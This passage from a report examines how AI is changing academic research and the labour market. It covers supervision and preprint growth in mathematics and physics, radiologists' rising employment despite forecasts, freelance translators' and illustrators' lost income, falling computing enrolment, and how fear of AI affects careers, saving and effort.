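Kagan-Kans spoke to seven theoretical physicists, including Raju and Karch, and all said that AI was beginning to transform their field. One difficulty is how to train the next generation. Supervisors have traditionally given new students a modest extension of a known calculation, which taught them the methods and the literature and sometimes led to a first publication. Until recently, some of the 50 benchmark problems would have suited this purpose. Raju, Karch and their co-authors now think such projects are inappropriate for beginners, unless everyone understands that the work is only for practice.

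A student can still learn from a problem that AI has solved, just as school pupils learn from sums that a calculator could do. But solving it no longer produces a new result, which is what impresses a hiring committee. Practice without publication may also feel pointless to a student whose classmates are publishing with AI.

At a physics conference in Denver, a session on how to future-proof a scientific career drew a crowd of young physicists who wanted practical advice, but Physics World reports that the discussion was much more philosophical.

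In mathematics, the evidence about supervision comes from free comments in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues. One student's adviser expected heavy use of AI, which left less time to learn slowly. Another respondent noticed professors sending students who asked for human help to AI. A third received AI-generated proofs to check from several professors and felt that this reduced a collaborator to a "machine checker". The researchers printed a random half of the comments, so these complaints are real, but their frequency is unknown.

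Secrecy seems to have grown too. Members of one research group had agreed to work on a problem without relying on AI for ideas. A visiting student saw their unfinished work and privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Other respondents had stopped discussing current projects or listing open problems at the end of their papers, because someone might use AI to solve them within days. If this is widespread, students will have fewer chances to find good problems.

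Some students found supervision easier. One no longer had to wait for a meeting with an adviser to clear up a question about a paper. Another thought AI was probably at least as helpful as their adviser. A third was working faster and on several projects at once but had become more pessimistic because AI might soon overtake them at the remaining tasks too.

### More papers, and more that mention AI

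Changes in publishing are easier to count than changes in supervision. Mathematicians and physicists post most of their new papers on the website arXiv before journals review them. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics papers there that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

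A sixfold rise in four months is too large to be due to chance, but it may not mean that six times as many mathematicians were using AI. Some who already used it may have started to say so as public debate about disclosure grew. One survey respondent still doubted that colleagues were being truthful about how much they used it.

Physicists are also posting more papers in high-energy theory, which studies the most basic particles and forces. In *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit (2026) counted about a third more submissions over three months in mid-2026 than in the same months of earlier years. In August, there were 49% more than a year before.

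Woit did not count how many of these papers acknowledged AI, so the link to AI is inferred from their timing. The link is plausible because submissions across all fields have grown at a similar pace. Gault (2026) reports that submissions doubled in two years, or about 41% a year, and that moderators could not keep up. From October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month (Torres, 2026, *No. 028*). *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still rose from about 40,400 in September to 42,000 in October.

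More papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. After a quick look through the August papers in high-energy theory, Woit saw no sign that they had become better or more interesting, and thought the opposite was more likely. He contrasted this with mathematics, where AI was producing striking new results. The physicist Emil Martinec finds Claude very useful for numerical work, but says it has no physical intuition and needs firm guidance. He expects more uninspired and derivative papers because AI helps people write them faster.

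The flood of papers is a problem for young researchers even if most of the papers are weak. When everyone can publish more, each paper counts for less in a job application. One survey respondent feared that employers would soon expect dozens of papers from each candidate, including papers that their authors do not fully understand.

### Posts, funding and admissions

None of this shows that universities have hired fewer mathematicians or physicists, cut their research funding or admitted fewer students because of AI. The survey measured expectations about jobs, the benchmark measured ability, and the submission counts measured papers. These changes are also too recent to have affected employment much. American universities usually advertise academic posts in the autumn and fill them over the winter and spring, so the first hiring round since the Navier–Stokes result will run into 2027. Many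 people who start jobs in late 2026 received their offers before the summer's results.

Universities may react even more slowly than that. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* cites tenure, conservative hiring and training that takes decades, and suggests that a drop in graduate enrolment could be five to seven years away. Universities also need people to teach mathematics to engineers, economists and other students, which protects some posts even if AI does more of the research.

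The survey respondents who worried about funding were concerned more about university administrators than about AI itself. One imagined an administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor. This respondent did not trust administrators to choose correctly if AI companies said the cheaper option was just as good. Another thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would grow, because somebody has to keep up with everything AI produces.

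In October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for workshops, check AI-assisted results and develop standards. Critics quoted by 凤凰网 said that the same amount would support only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of the money would help AI companies process their own output. In November the German Mathematical Society called for better conditions for young researchers, who are under the most pressure to prove themselves.

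Young mathematicians could also change the job market by acting on their fears. If many of them leave before universities cut any posts, those who stay will face less competition, and the 76% who expect a harder job search could be wrong. The search will be harder if universities cut posts faster than people leave. The number of young mathematicians would fall in both cases, so researchers will have to count vacancies and applicants separately to tell whether people were displaced or chose to leave.

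## Radiologists, translators and illustrators

Radiologists and translators heard years before mathematicians did that machines would replace them, and illustrators have competed with image generators since 2022. Enough time has passed to compare their fears with what happened. There are more radiologists now than when the warnings began, they are better paid, and hospitals still cannot find enough of them. Translators and illustrators who find clients through online platforms have lost work and income. Layoff counts do not include these losses because freelancers cannot be laid off.

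### Hinton's forecast

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added that it might take ten.

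The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over reading images, a subject he knew well. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals use them and what insurers will cover, and he knew much less about those things.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed of change, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

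### What radiologists and medical students expected

Three years after the forecast, few radiologists expected AI to replace them completely. In 2019, *An international survey on AI in radiology* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,041 radiologists and trainees in 54 countries whether AI put the diagnostic radiologist's job in danger. Of these, 13% said yes and 25% said maybe, which the study combines to report that 38% fear replacement. But 82% of that group said their reason was that the role would change, and only 42 people, or 4% of all respondents, suspected full replacement. Knowing what they did about AI, 77% would still have chosen radiology.

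Respondents who said they knew only the basics of AI were more likely to be afraid, and those with intermediate or advanced knowledge were less likely. This differs from Gallup's finding that frequent AI users are the most worried workers. Perhaps radiologists who knew more about AI in 2019 were less afraid because they knew how little the software in hospitals could do. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only 2% to 14% of the members of the Italian, French and Dutch radiology societies replied.

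Later surveys of radiologists also found that most were not seriously worried. The review *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* reports that 89% of those in a 2021 Italian study were not afraid of losing their job to AI, and that more of them worried about their standing among other doctors than about losing their job. *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that 28% of Indian radiologists and trainees rated their concern that AI would take over radiologists' jobs within ten years at 4 or 5 out of 5.

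Medical students know the work less well than radiologists do. Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, surveyed 476 Saudi students in 2019, and 31% expected AI to replace radiologists. In a more recent Palestinian survey, *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, 32% expected this within their lifetime. Two surveys in different countries cannot show a trend, but the belief was still common after hospitals had spent years hiring more radiologists. That hiring does not rule out replacement later, for example by 2060.

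### What happened to the profession

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The platform benefits from talk of a shortage, but higher pay also suggests there is one.

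Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts average pay at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same years, so purchasing power rose by closer to 10%. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives an average of $571,000 for 2025, from a survey by the medical website Medscape. Comparing Medscape's 2025 figure with the 2015 figure from Works in Progress would exaggerate the rise.

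British data are more complete because the head of every radiology department answers the yearly census. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the number of senior radiologists, measured as full-time posts, grew by 4.3% in a year. In England, the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 9%. The college estimates that the country has 32% fewer senior radiologists than it needs.

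That shortfall is an estimate of medical need, not of hospitals' ability to hire, and it comes from a body that campaigns for more posts. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze because of tight budgets, twice the share of the year before. But hospitals also spent £362 million on outsourced reading, extra shifts and temporary doctors, more than twice the 2021 figure, so they were paying for work that their own staff could not cover.

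Radiology training posts in the United States have increased while applicants have declined. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a record 1,478 posts, 5% more than in 2025. Applicants for diagnostic radiology were 14% below their 2023 peak, according to RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever*, which lists uncertainty about AI as one possible reason. Programmes still filled 97.6% of the posts. In Britain, the number of applicants per training post rose from about four in 2013 to eleven in 2025. British students have heard the same predictions about AI, so fear of it does not reliably drive doctors away from radiology, although competition for medical training in general may explain some of the British increase.

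### Why demand grew while AI read images

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, and three quarters of British radiology departments use some form of AI. But most of the models described by Works in Progress detect a single condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital.

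An earlier technology had already shown that good test results may not carry over into practice. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. By 2010, radiologists were using such software to read about 74% of American mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using it did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

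British radiologists describe something similar with newer tools. Among departments that use AI to help interpret images, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three quarters noticed no effect. One radiologist who responded to the census said AI slowed down reports on acute strokes because each result had to be checked and any error explained. In these departments AI assists a doctor who still reads the scan, so the results give little indication of how many radiologists a hospital would need if it could skip that reading.

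For now, American hospitals mostly can't skip the physician's reading of a scan. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, since one faulty program could harm many patients. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, believes that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion column that disagrees with him. If he is right, the rules are protecting jobs that the technology could eliminate, though they are also protecting patients if Works in Progress is right about accuracy.

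Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When a hospital in Vancouver replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT. Between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals went digital, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. The effect on radiologists depends on which grows faster:

change in radiologists needed = growth in scans / growth in scans read per radiologist

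With 60% more scans and a 27% gain in productivity, hospitals would need 26% more radiologists (1.60 / 1.27). With a 98% gain, they would need 19% fewer (1.60 / 1.98) if CT grew only as fast as other imaging. CT probably grew faster, because whole-body scans of accident victims went from rare to common. The calculation is only an illustration, since the figures come from two countries, but Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs in the change.

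Reading scans is also only part of the job. Radiologists advise other doctors, supervise examinations, teach and perform procedures such as biopsies. Estimates of the share of their time spent reading scans range from 36% in Works in Progress to 48% in the British census. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) uses 67%, but that figure includes performing examinations as well as interpreting them.

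Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, estimated task by task how much time AI could save within five years. He projects a 33% reduction in radiologists' hours (range 14% to 49%). The largest savings would come from using AI to draft reports and to clear normal mammograms and X-rays without a doctor. Many of the inputs are his own judgments, and he thinks the result is probably at the high end.

He concludes that growth in imaging will more than offset the saving, but the balance is closer on his central numbers. Scan volume would have to rise by 49% (1 / 0.67 = 1.49) to fill the hours freed by a 33% cut. CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is equivalent to growth of about 41% in five years. At that rate, radiologists would have about 6% less work (1.41 × 0.67 = 0.94). The existing shortage of radiologists could absorb a fall of that size, but much less easily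 the 49% cut in hours that is his upper estimate.

Gans argues that radiologists' success should make people in other jobs more confident, because radiology looked like an easy target for AI and has survived. This argument applies best to jobs with the same protections. Clients who want a product manual translated don't have to use a licensed translator, no insurer insists that a human sign the work, and the translator is often self-employed.

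### Translators

The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Yilmaz and colleagues of translators on an online platform for freelancers. Google Translate became available for different language pairs at different times, so the researchers compared pairs that had it with pairs that did not yet. Translators completed 13% to 20% fewer jobs involving routine texts. Prices hardly changed, but translators earned less because they had less work.

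ChatGPT brought translators a larger loss. For *AI and Jobs* (2023), Qiao and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare freelance translators with freelance construction designers, whose work a chatbot could not easily do. Their sample was 2,276 people after they matched workers with similar records. Translators' earnings from jobs in their own field fell by an estimated 29.7% relative to the designers (1 − e^−0.353, where −0.353 is the estimated effect on a logarithmic scale).

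A good year for the designers would make the loss look bigger. The researchers also could not see work outside the platform, so a translator who moved a regular client to direct payment would appear to have lost that income. Even so, a gap of 30% within months is far greater than anything found in national employment data.

Translators who keep their clients are often moved to post-editing, in which the client runs the text through a machine first and pays the translator a lower rate to correct the result. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that translators dislike post-editing and that some online agencies impose it on them at poor rates. The table uses invented figures.

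| | Translating from scratch | Post-editing a good draft | Post-editing a poor draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per word | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Words per hour | 300 | 500 | 350 |
| Pay per hour | $30 | $25 | $17.50 |

At half the rate, the translator has to work twice as fast to earn the same per hour, but in this example a good draft makes the work only two thirds faster. The translator also needs more text to fill the week. Suppose clients supply 12,000 words a week, which used to take 40 hours and bring in $1,200. With good drafts, the same text takes 24 hours and brings in $600. The translator's income has halved, but a labour survey that measures only whether people have a job would show no change.

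The lower rate is based on the assumption that the machine has done most of the work and the translator only has to fix it. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) objects that translators lose responsibility for the whole text and receive fragments without context, which makes their expertise seem more limited than it is. A fluent draft may reverse the meaning of one clause in a contract, and the translator has to understand both legal systems well enough to notice. A client who cannot read the translation may not see the value of that knowledge until an error causes a problem.

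The translation market seems to be splitting. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes continuing demand for excellent translators in high-priced work, pressure on cheap work, and healthy employment for linguists in technical jobs. It also mentions reports of translators leaving the industry and complaints of a shortage of subtitlers. These reports are anecdotal, but they show why a shortage is weak evidence that a profession is doing well. Pay rose during the shortage of radiologists in America, whereas the complaints about subtitlers come from a part of the market known for poorly paid post-editing.

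### Illustrators and writers on freelance platforms

Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney became available in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Hui, Reshef and Zhou used records from Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, to compare freelancers whose services these tools could imitate with other freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing had about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports similar losses for freelancers in design, image editing and art after the image generators appeared.

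The gap between the two writing figures means that each job also paid about 3% less (0.95 / 0.98), so a count of jobs would have missed more than half of the lost income. The effects are small compared with the 30% fall for translators, but they date from the first months after the tools came out, and the tools have improved greatly since.

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than others and may have done worse. In the payroll data, by contrast, experienced employees kept their jobs while employers hired fewer beginners. One possible reason for the difference is that top-rated freelancers charge more, so clients save more by replacing their work with generated pictures that are good enough.

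Studies that count job advertisements find larger effects. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises work by Demirci and colleagues in which postings for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs, and postings for image creation fell by 17%. These figures may differ from the 2% partly because Hui, Reshef and Zhou measured how much work individual freelancers had, while Demirci and colleagues measured how much work clients offered. If 100 illustrators share 100 jobs and clients then post only 83, each illustrator has 17% less work on average. If ten illustrators leave, the remaining 90 have only 8% less than before. Some freelancers withdrew from the platforms, so the loss per remaining freelancer understates the loss to the profession.

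Studies do not fully agree on how AI has affected demand for image work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) grouped Upwork jobs by the skills they required and found a substantial fall in demand after ChatGPT's release. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* notes that this fall was in writing and coding, not image work. This need not contradict the other results. ChatGPT could not make images at first, so a study of its release could easily miss a decline that began with Midjourney.

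Freelancers' own accounts fit the larger estimates better. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of these, 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human freelancers, and 13 did both. Ten of the 11 participants in design and media used the tools. One designer said AI now took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result.

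Thirty interviews cannot show how common such losses are, and people who had already given up freelancing were probably hard to find. Most participants worked in design, media or technology-related services, and few would count as book or magazine illustrators. The platform studies also underrepresent these illustrators. They cover logos, edited photographs and short commissions better than year-long picture book projects, and they omit illustrators who work through agents.

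### Comparing the professions

| | Fear or perceived threat | Number of jobs | Pay | Volume of work | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 38% saw a definite or possible danger in 2019, 4% expected full replacement | US: up about 10% in ten years. UK: up 4.3% in 2025 | US: up 48% from 2015 to 2025, before inflation | US caseloads: up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 | Good for UK posts, weaker for US vacancies and for fear |
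| Translators | Anecdotal reports of people leaving | Not measured by the platform studies | Platform earnings down about 30% after ChatGPT | Routine jobs down 13–20% after Google Translate | Good comparisons, but platforms only |
| Illustrators and designers | 7 of 11 Bangladeshi design and media freelancers said AI was replacing work | Not measured by the platform studies | Platform earnings down | Postings for images down 17% | Platforms only, few book illustrators |
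| Freelance writers | Some of those interviewed by Anthropic expected work to become harder to find | Not measured by the platform studies | Platform earnings down about 5% | Postings for writing and coding down 21% | Platforms only, mostly early effects |

Employment statistics are most informative about radiologists, the profession with the least measured harm. This report has no reliable headcount for translators and illustrators, where harm has been measured. Freelancers also rarely lose all their work at once. They lose one client, then accept a lower rate from another, and may still call themselves illustrators when most of their income comes from something else.

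Employment status affects how quickly a loss of work appears. A hospital that needs fewer readings still has contracts with its radiologists, while a client who needs fewer illustrations can post fewer jobs. But Qiao and colleagues also studied web developers on the platform, who completed more jobs and earned more after ChatGPT's release. Other studies of freelance platforms found falling demand for coding, so this result is uncertain. If it holds, freelance status alone cannot explain what happened to translators.

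Elastic demand, in which buyers want much more of something when it becomes cheaper or faster, does not protect a profession by itself either. It creates work for experts only if an expert has to handle each additional unit. Cheap machine translation has surely led people to translate far more text, including emails, reviews and web pages that nobody would have paid to have translated, but most of that extra text never reaches a translator. In radiology, every extra scan still needs a doctor because of payment rules and liability.

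Buyers' standards matter most where no rule requires an expert. A café owner can see at a glance whether a generated logo will do, and a slightly dull one does little harm, but a hospital cannot tell so easily that software has missed a tumour. Translation falls in between, since a rough version is enough for a hotel review but could be disastrous in a contract or a medicine leaflet. This would explain why cheap work declined first, although it fits poorly with the losses of top-rated freelancers on Upwork.

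Three or four professions are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed, particularly as radiologists have nearly all the advantages at once. A change in payment rules would be a better test. If American public insurers began to pay for mammograms read only by AI, radiologists would keep their salaries, training and other tasks but lose the guarantee that every scan needs a radiologist. Langlotz assumes that AI could read half of all mammograms alone. Breast radiologists' pay and vacancies over the following years would show how much the profession's success had depended on that guarantee.

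## What the fear itself changes

Fear of AI can change professional life before AI replaces anyone, because people decide what to study, where to work and how much to save partly on what they expect of the next ten years. Suppose a translator can take a $20,000 course in patent law that would raise their income by $5,000 a year for ten years, returning $50,000 in total. If the translator believes AI has a 20% chance each year of making the new skill permanently worthless, the expected return falls to about $17,900 (5,000 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰)). That is less than the course costs, so skipping it makes sense. But if the skill would have kept its value, the translator has missed a net gain of $30,000 and clients have one fewer specialist to hire.

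### Students are leaving computing

The best-documented change is in what American students choose to study. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in one year by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) cites Clearinghouse figures showing that computing enrolment fell over two years by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students.

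These are early figures from about 46% of institutions, and final numbers will follow in January (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). The yearly declines also don't quite add up to the two-year loss of 27%, probably because each release covers a different set of colleges. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center put the graduate decline in autumn 2025 at 14.0%, and a further 10.4% decline makes about 23% (1 − 0.86 × 0.896).

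Fewer students want a computing degree, but many still want to learn some computing. According to an AI-written news brief from DoNews (2026), Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied 1,019 colleges and found that enrolment in computing courses fell by 4.6% in 2025–2026, the first fall in about 20 years. The number of undergraduates majoring in computing at four-year colleges fell by 8.1%, from 659,700 to 606,100. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes the same split in its title.

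Other students have moved to the neighbouring subjects of data science and data analytics, where the National Student Clearinghouse counted nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025. Federal statistics have had a separate category for these programmes only since 2020, so some of the decline in computing may come from students who would have chosen computing if data science had not been on offer.

The graduate figures are weak evidence of fear because other things were keeping students away. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, reports that the number of master's students in science, engineering and health fell by 4.9% in 2025, largely because fewer students arrived on temporary visas. In 2026 new caps on graduate loans took effect, and master's enrolment across all subjects fell by 3.7%.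 The undergraduate decline is harder to explain by visas or loan caps.

### Fear or a poor job market

*Το ChatGPT... κλείνει το «σπίτι της Πληροφορικής»* (2026), from the Greek news site iefimerida.gr, announced that ChatGPT was closing the "house" of computing. Light's research did not establish that AI caused the decline. Students may have noticed that computing graduates were struggling to find work.

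In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1% and attribute part of it to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom. Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. One student they interviewed, Jack Zemke of Tulane University, had sent hundreds of applications, most of which employers ignored. A younger student who knows someone like Zemke has a good reason to choose nursing without holding any view about AI. Computing enrolment also fell in the early 2000s, after many internet companies collapsed, when AI was no threat to programmers.

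The timing fits both explanations. At Stanford, 70 fewer students received computing degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14% (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most of the class of 2026 would have chosen a subject by about 2024, when hiring was already weak and AI could do much less programming than it can now.

Elsewhere the decline came later. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes enrollment booming and then falling sharply on large and small campuses. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, it reports, the number of computing undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 in 2025. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computing majors in its final year and 34 in the year below. Students there must choose a major by the end of their second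 year, so the larger group had chosen by spring 2025 and the smaller by spring 2026. AI improved quickly in that year, but the job market for beginners stayed poor.

Asking students directly is of limited help. Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 28 computing students at the University of Toronto and interviewed 25 of them. The table shows how much the 28 students agreed with some of the survey's statements, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral.

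| Statement, shortened | Average score |
|---|---|
| I have learned new skills in my field, or been motivated to, because of AI | 4.82 |
| I am stressed or anxious about my career prospects because of AI | 4.54 |
| I have felt discouraged from entering certain roles or industries | 4.29 |
| I have learned skills outside my field, or been motivated to | 3.61 |
| I have considered leaving my field, or have left one | 3.21 |
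| I have decided against courses I wanted to take | 2.61 |

The anxiety is milder than the paper's title suggests. Farooqi and colleagues write that 23 of the 28 students scored their stress at 4 or higher, but 12 of those 23 chose the neutral answer. Students recruited by a flyer about AI and jobs are probably more worried than their classmates. But the survey included only people still studying computing, so it missed anyone whom fear had already driven away.

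In the interviews, students who were anxious about AI often talked about the job market. Some said that AI had taken the junior developer jobs they would have applied for. One felt stressed by news that big technology companies were replacing developers. Many responded by going further into computing, taking more AI courses or planning a graduate degree, while some added a second major. International students felt extra pressure because they needed a job to stay in Canada. If these students are typical, fear changes what people learn within computing more often than it makes them leave.

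Better data could partly separate fear from the job market:

- Beginners' job prospects vary between regions, while news about AI is much the same everywhere. If enrolment fell most at colleges where local employers had cut junior hiring, students would seem to be responding to the market.
- Some subjects have high exposure to AI but still offer graduates plenty of jobs. A fall in applications there would point to fear. Comparing computing with health is no use for this, because health has both lower exposure and better job prospects.
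- Researchers could randomly give applicants either current figures on graduate employment or a demonstration of what AI can do, then see which one changes their choice of subject.

Even perfect data would not fully separate the effects of fear from the effects of displacement. If AI is one reason employers hire fewer young people in exposed occupations, a student who avoids computing because of the job market is responding to displacement that has already happened to someone else. Only a student who expects the market to get worse by graduation is acting on fear in the strict sense.

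### Leaving a career

Experienced workers have more to lose by changing direction. On 6 November 2026 The Guardian published interviews by Amelia Penniman with Americans who had left white-collar careers because they expected AI to take away much of the work. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) describes three of them. A software engineer who asked to be called Chris joined the police after a decade in corporate programming. Vanessa Hsia, 30, left public relations to study comparative literature, and a former advertising producer now works as a barista while trying to become an actor.

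None of the three had been laid off, as far as the account shows, and fear was seldom their only reason. Chris said AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding and made corporate work feel insecure. Hsia cited burnout and an industry that put quantity before quality. In Canada, Jim O'Quinn, 54, similarly gave up graphic design in 2023 to become a personal trainer because he thought AI was already devaluing his skill, rather than because he expected it to.

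Such stories can't show how common these departures are. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes others who moved from office work into teaching, health care and the trades, but a reporter looking for people who have left will find them even if they are very rare. *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers* (Hale, 2026) reports that a growing number of skilled workers have seen colleagues leave after AI changed their work. That measure overstates departures, because everyone on a team can report the same one.

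Payroll records show no sign that workers are leaving jobs exposed to AI in large numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that departures have slowed since 2022, even in these jobs. The records do not distinguish an engineer who joins another software firm from one who joins the police, so they could hide a small number of career changers. A government survey that asks the same people about their occupation a year apart could reveal them.

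Fear may also keep people in their current jobs. Makridis found that workers were more likely to look for another job when they feared losing their own, but workers who look don't always leave. Few employers are hiring, and an accountant who thinks AI threatens all accountants gains little by moving to another firm.

### Saving and spending

Someone who thinks they might lose their job has a reason to save beforehand. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 a month and thinks there is a 20% chance of losing the job within two years and then going six months without pay. The expected loss is $7,200 (0.20 × 6 × $6,000), which the worker could cover by saving $300 a month for two years. If the real chance is only 2%, saving $30 a month would have been enough to cover the expected loss.

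Economists studied this behaviour long before generative AI. In *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, Stephens (2004) found that older American workers' own estimates of their risk of job loss helped predict who would later lose a job. In *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, Hendren (2017) found that households cut spending when they learn a job is at risk, before any loss occurs, and that spouses become more likely to work.

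Fear of AI may have weaker effects than news of a plant closing. A factory worker who hears that the plant is closing knows roughly when the pay will stop, but a radiologist who thinks AI may take over some day does not. To measure the effect on spending, researchers could ask people who agree to share their bank records the two-year question from Hartley and colleagues. If spending falls in households whose estimate rises from 5% to 30%, but not in similar households whose estimate stays the same, the fear is probably causing people to spend less.

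The effect on the economy could be large even if the fear is mistaken. If fear of AI led most workers to unnecessarily save an extra $270 a month, restaurants, shops and builders would lose customers and might lay off staff whose jobs AI cannot do.

### Effort and the wish to quit

Workers who expect AI to replace them may also put less into the job they still have. Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation*, a study from Keio University in Tokyo, start from an older economic theory in which people work hard partly because they want to keep a job that pays well. The threat of dismissal loses force if the job may disappear anyway. A worker makes an effort only if:

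pay ≥ value of being unemployed + e × (r + b + π + q) / q

Here e is the cost of effort to the worker, r is the discount rate, b is the usual rate of job loss, π is the additional rate the worker expects from AI, and q is the rate at which employers catch and dismiss people who slack. With invented values of $10,000 for e, 0.05 for r, 0.10 for b and 0.25 for q, the job has to be worth $16,000 a year more than unemployment. If the worker also expects a 0.10 rate of job loss from AI, that rises to $20,000, and an employer who does not pay the difference gets less effort.

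Between December 2025 and February 2026, Yamada and colleagues conducted an online survey of 9,117 employed people in Japan who had used AI. About 17% agreed at least somewhat that they were anxious about AI replacing their job, and 47% strongly disagreed.

Because a pessimist may both fear AI and dislike work, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the fear but has no other way of affecting the outcome. Theirs was an index from the International Labour Organization of how far generative AI could automate each occupation, from 0 to 1. A person's temperament does not change the score of their occupation. The method asks whether people in higher-scoring occupations are more anxious and less engaged, and divides one gap by the other:

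effect of anxiety = gap in engagement / gap in anxiety

In the linear version of the study, when two occupations are 0.2 apart on the index, workers in one are about 0.16 points more anxious, on a seven-point scale, and about 0.33 points less engaged, on a scale from 3 to 12, than workers in the other. Dividing the engagement difference by the anxiety difference suggests that each extra point of anxiety lowers engagement by about 2.1 points. Workers also found their jobs less meaningful.

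That effect is too large to believe. Someone who moved four steps up the scale, from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat agree", would lose more than eight of the nine points between the highest and lowest possible engagement. Makridis followed the same workers over time and found a far smaller drop.

A likely reason is that exposure is related to engagement other than through anxiety. Clerical jobs score high on the index, and clerks may have found their work less engaging than nurses did long before ChatGPT. The researchers controlled for education, income and type of employment but could not control for broad occupation. Because the method divides by a small gap in anxiety, it multiplies any such difference in engagement by about six. The researchers got similar results with a Japanese index of automation risk, in which experts judged both AI and robots, but that index also compares occupations,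 so it has the same weakness.

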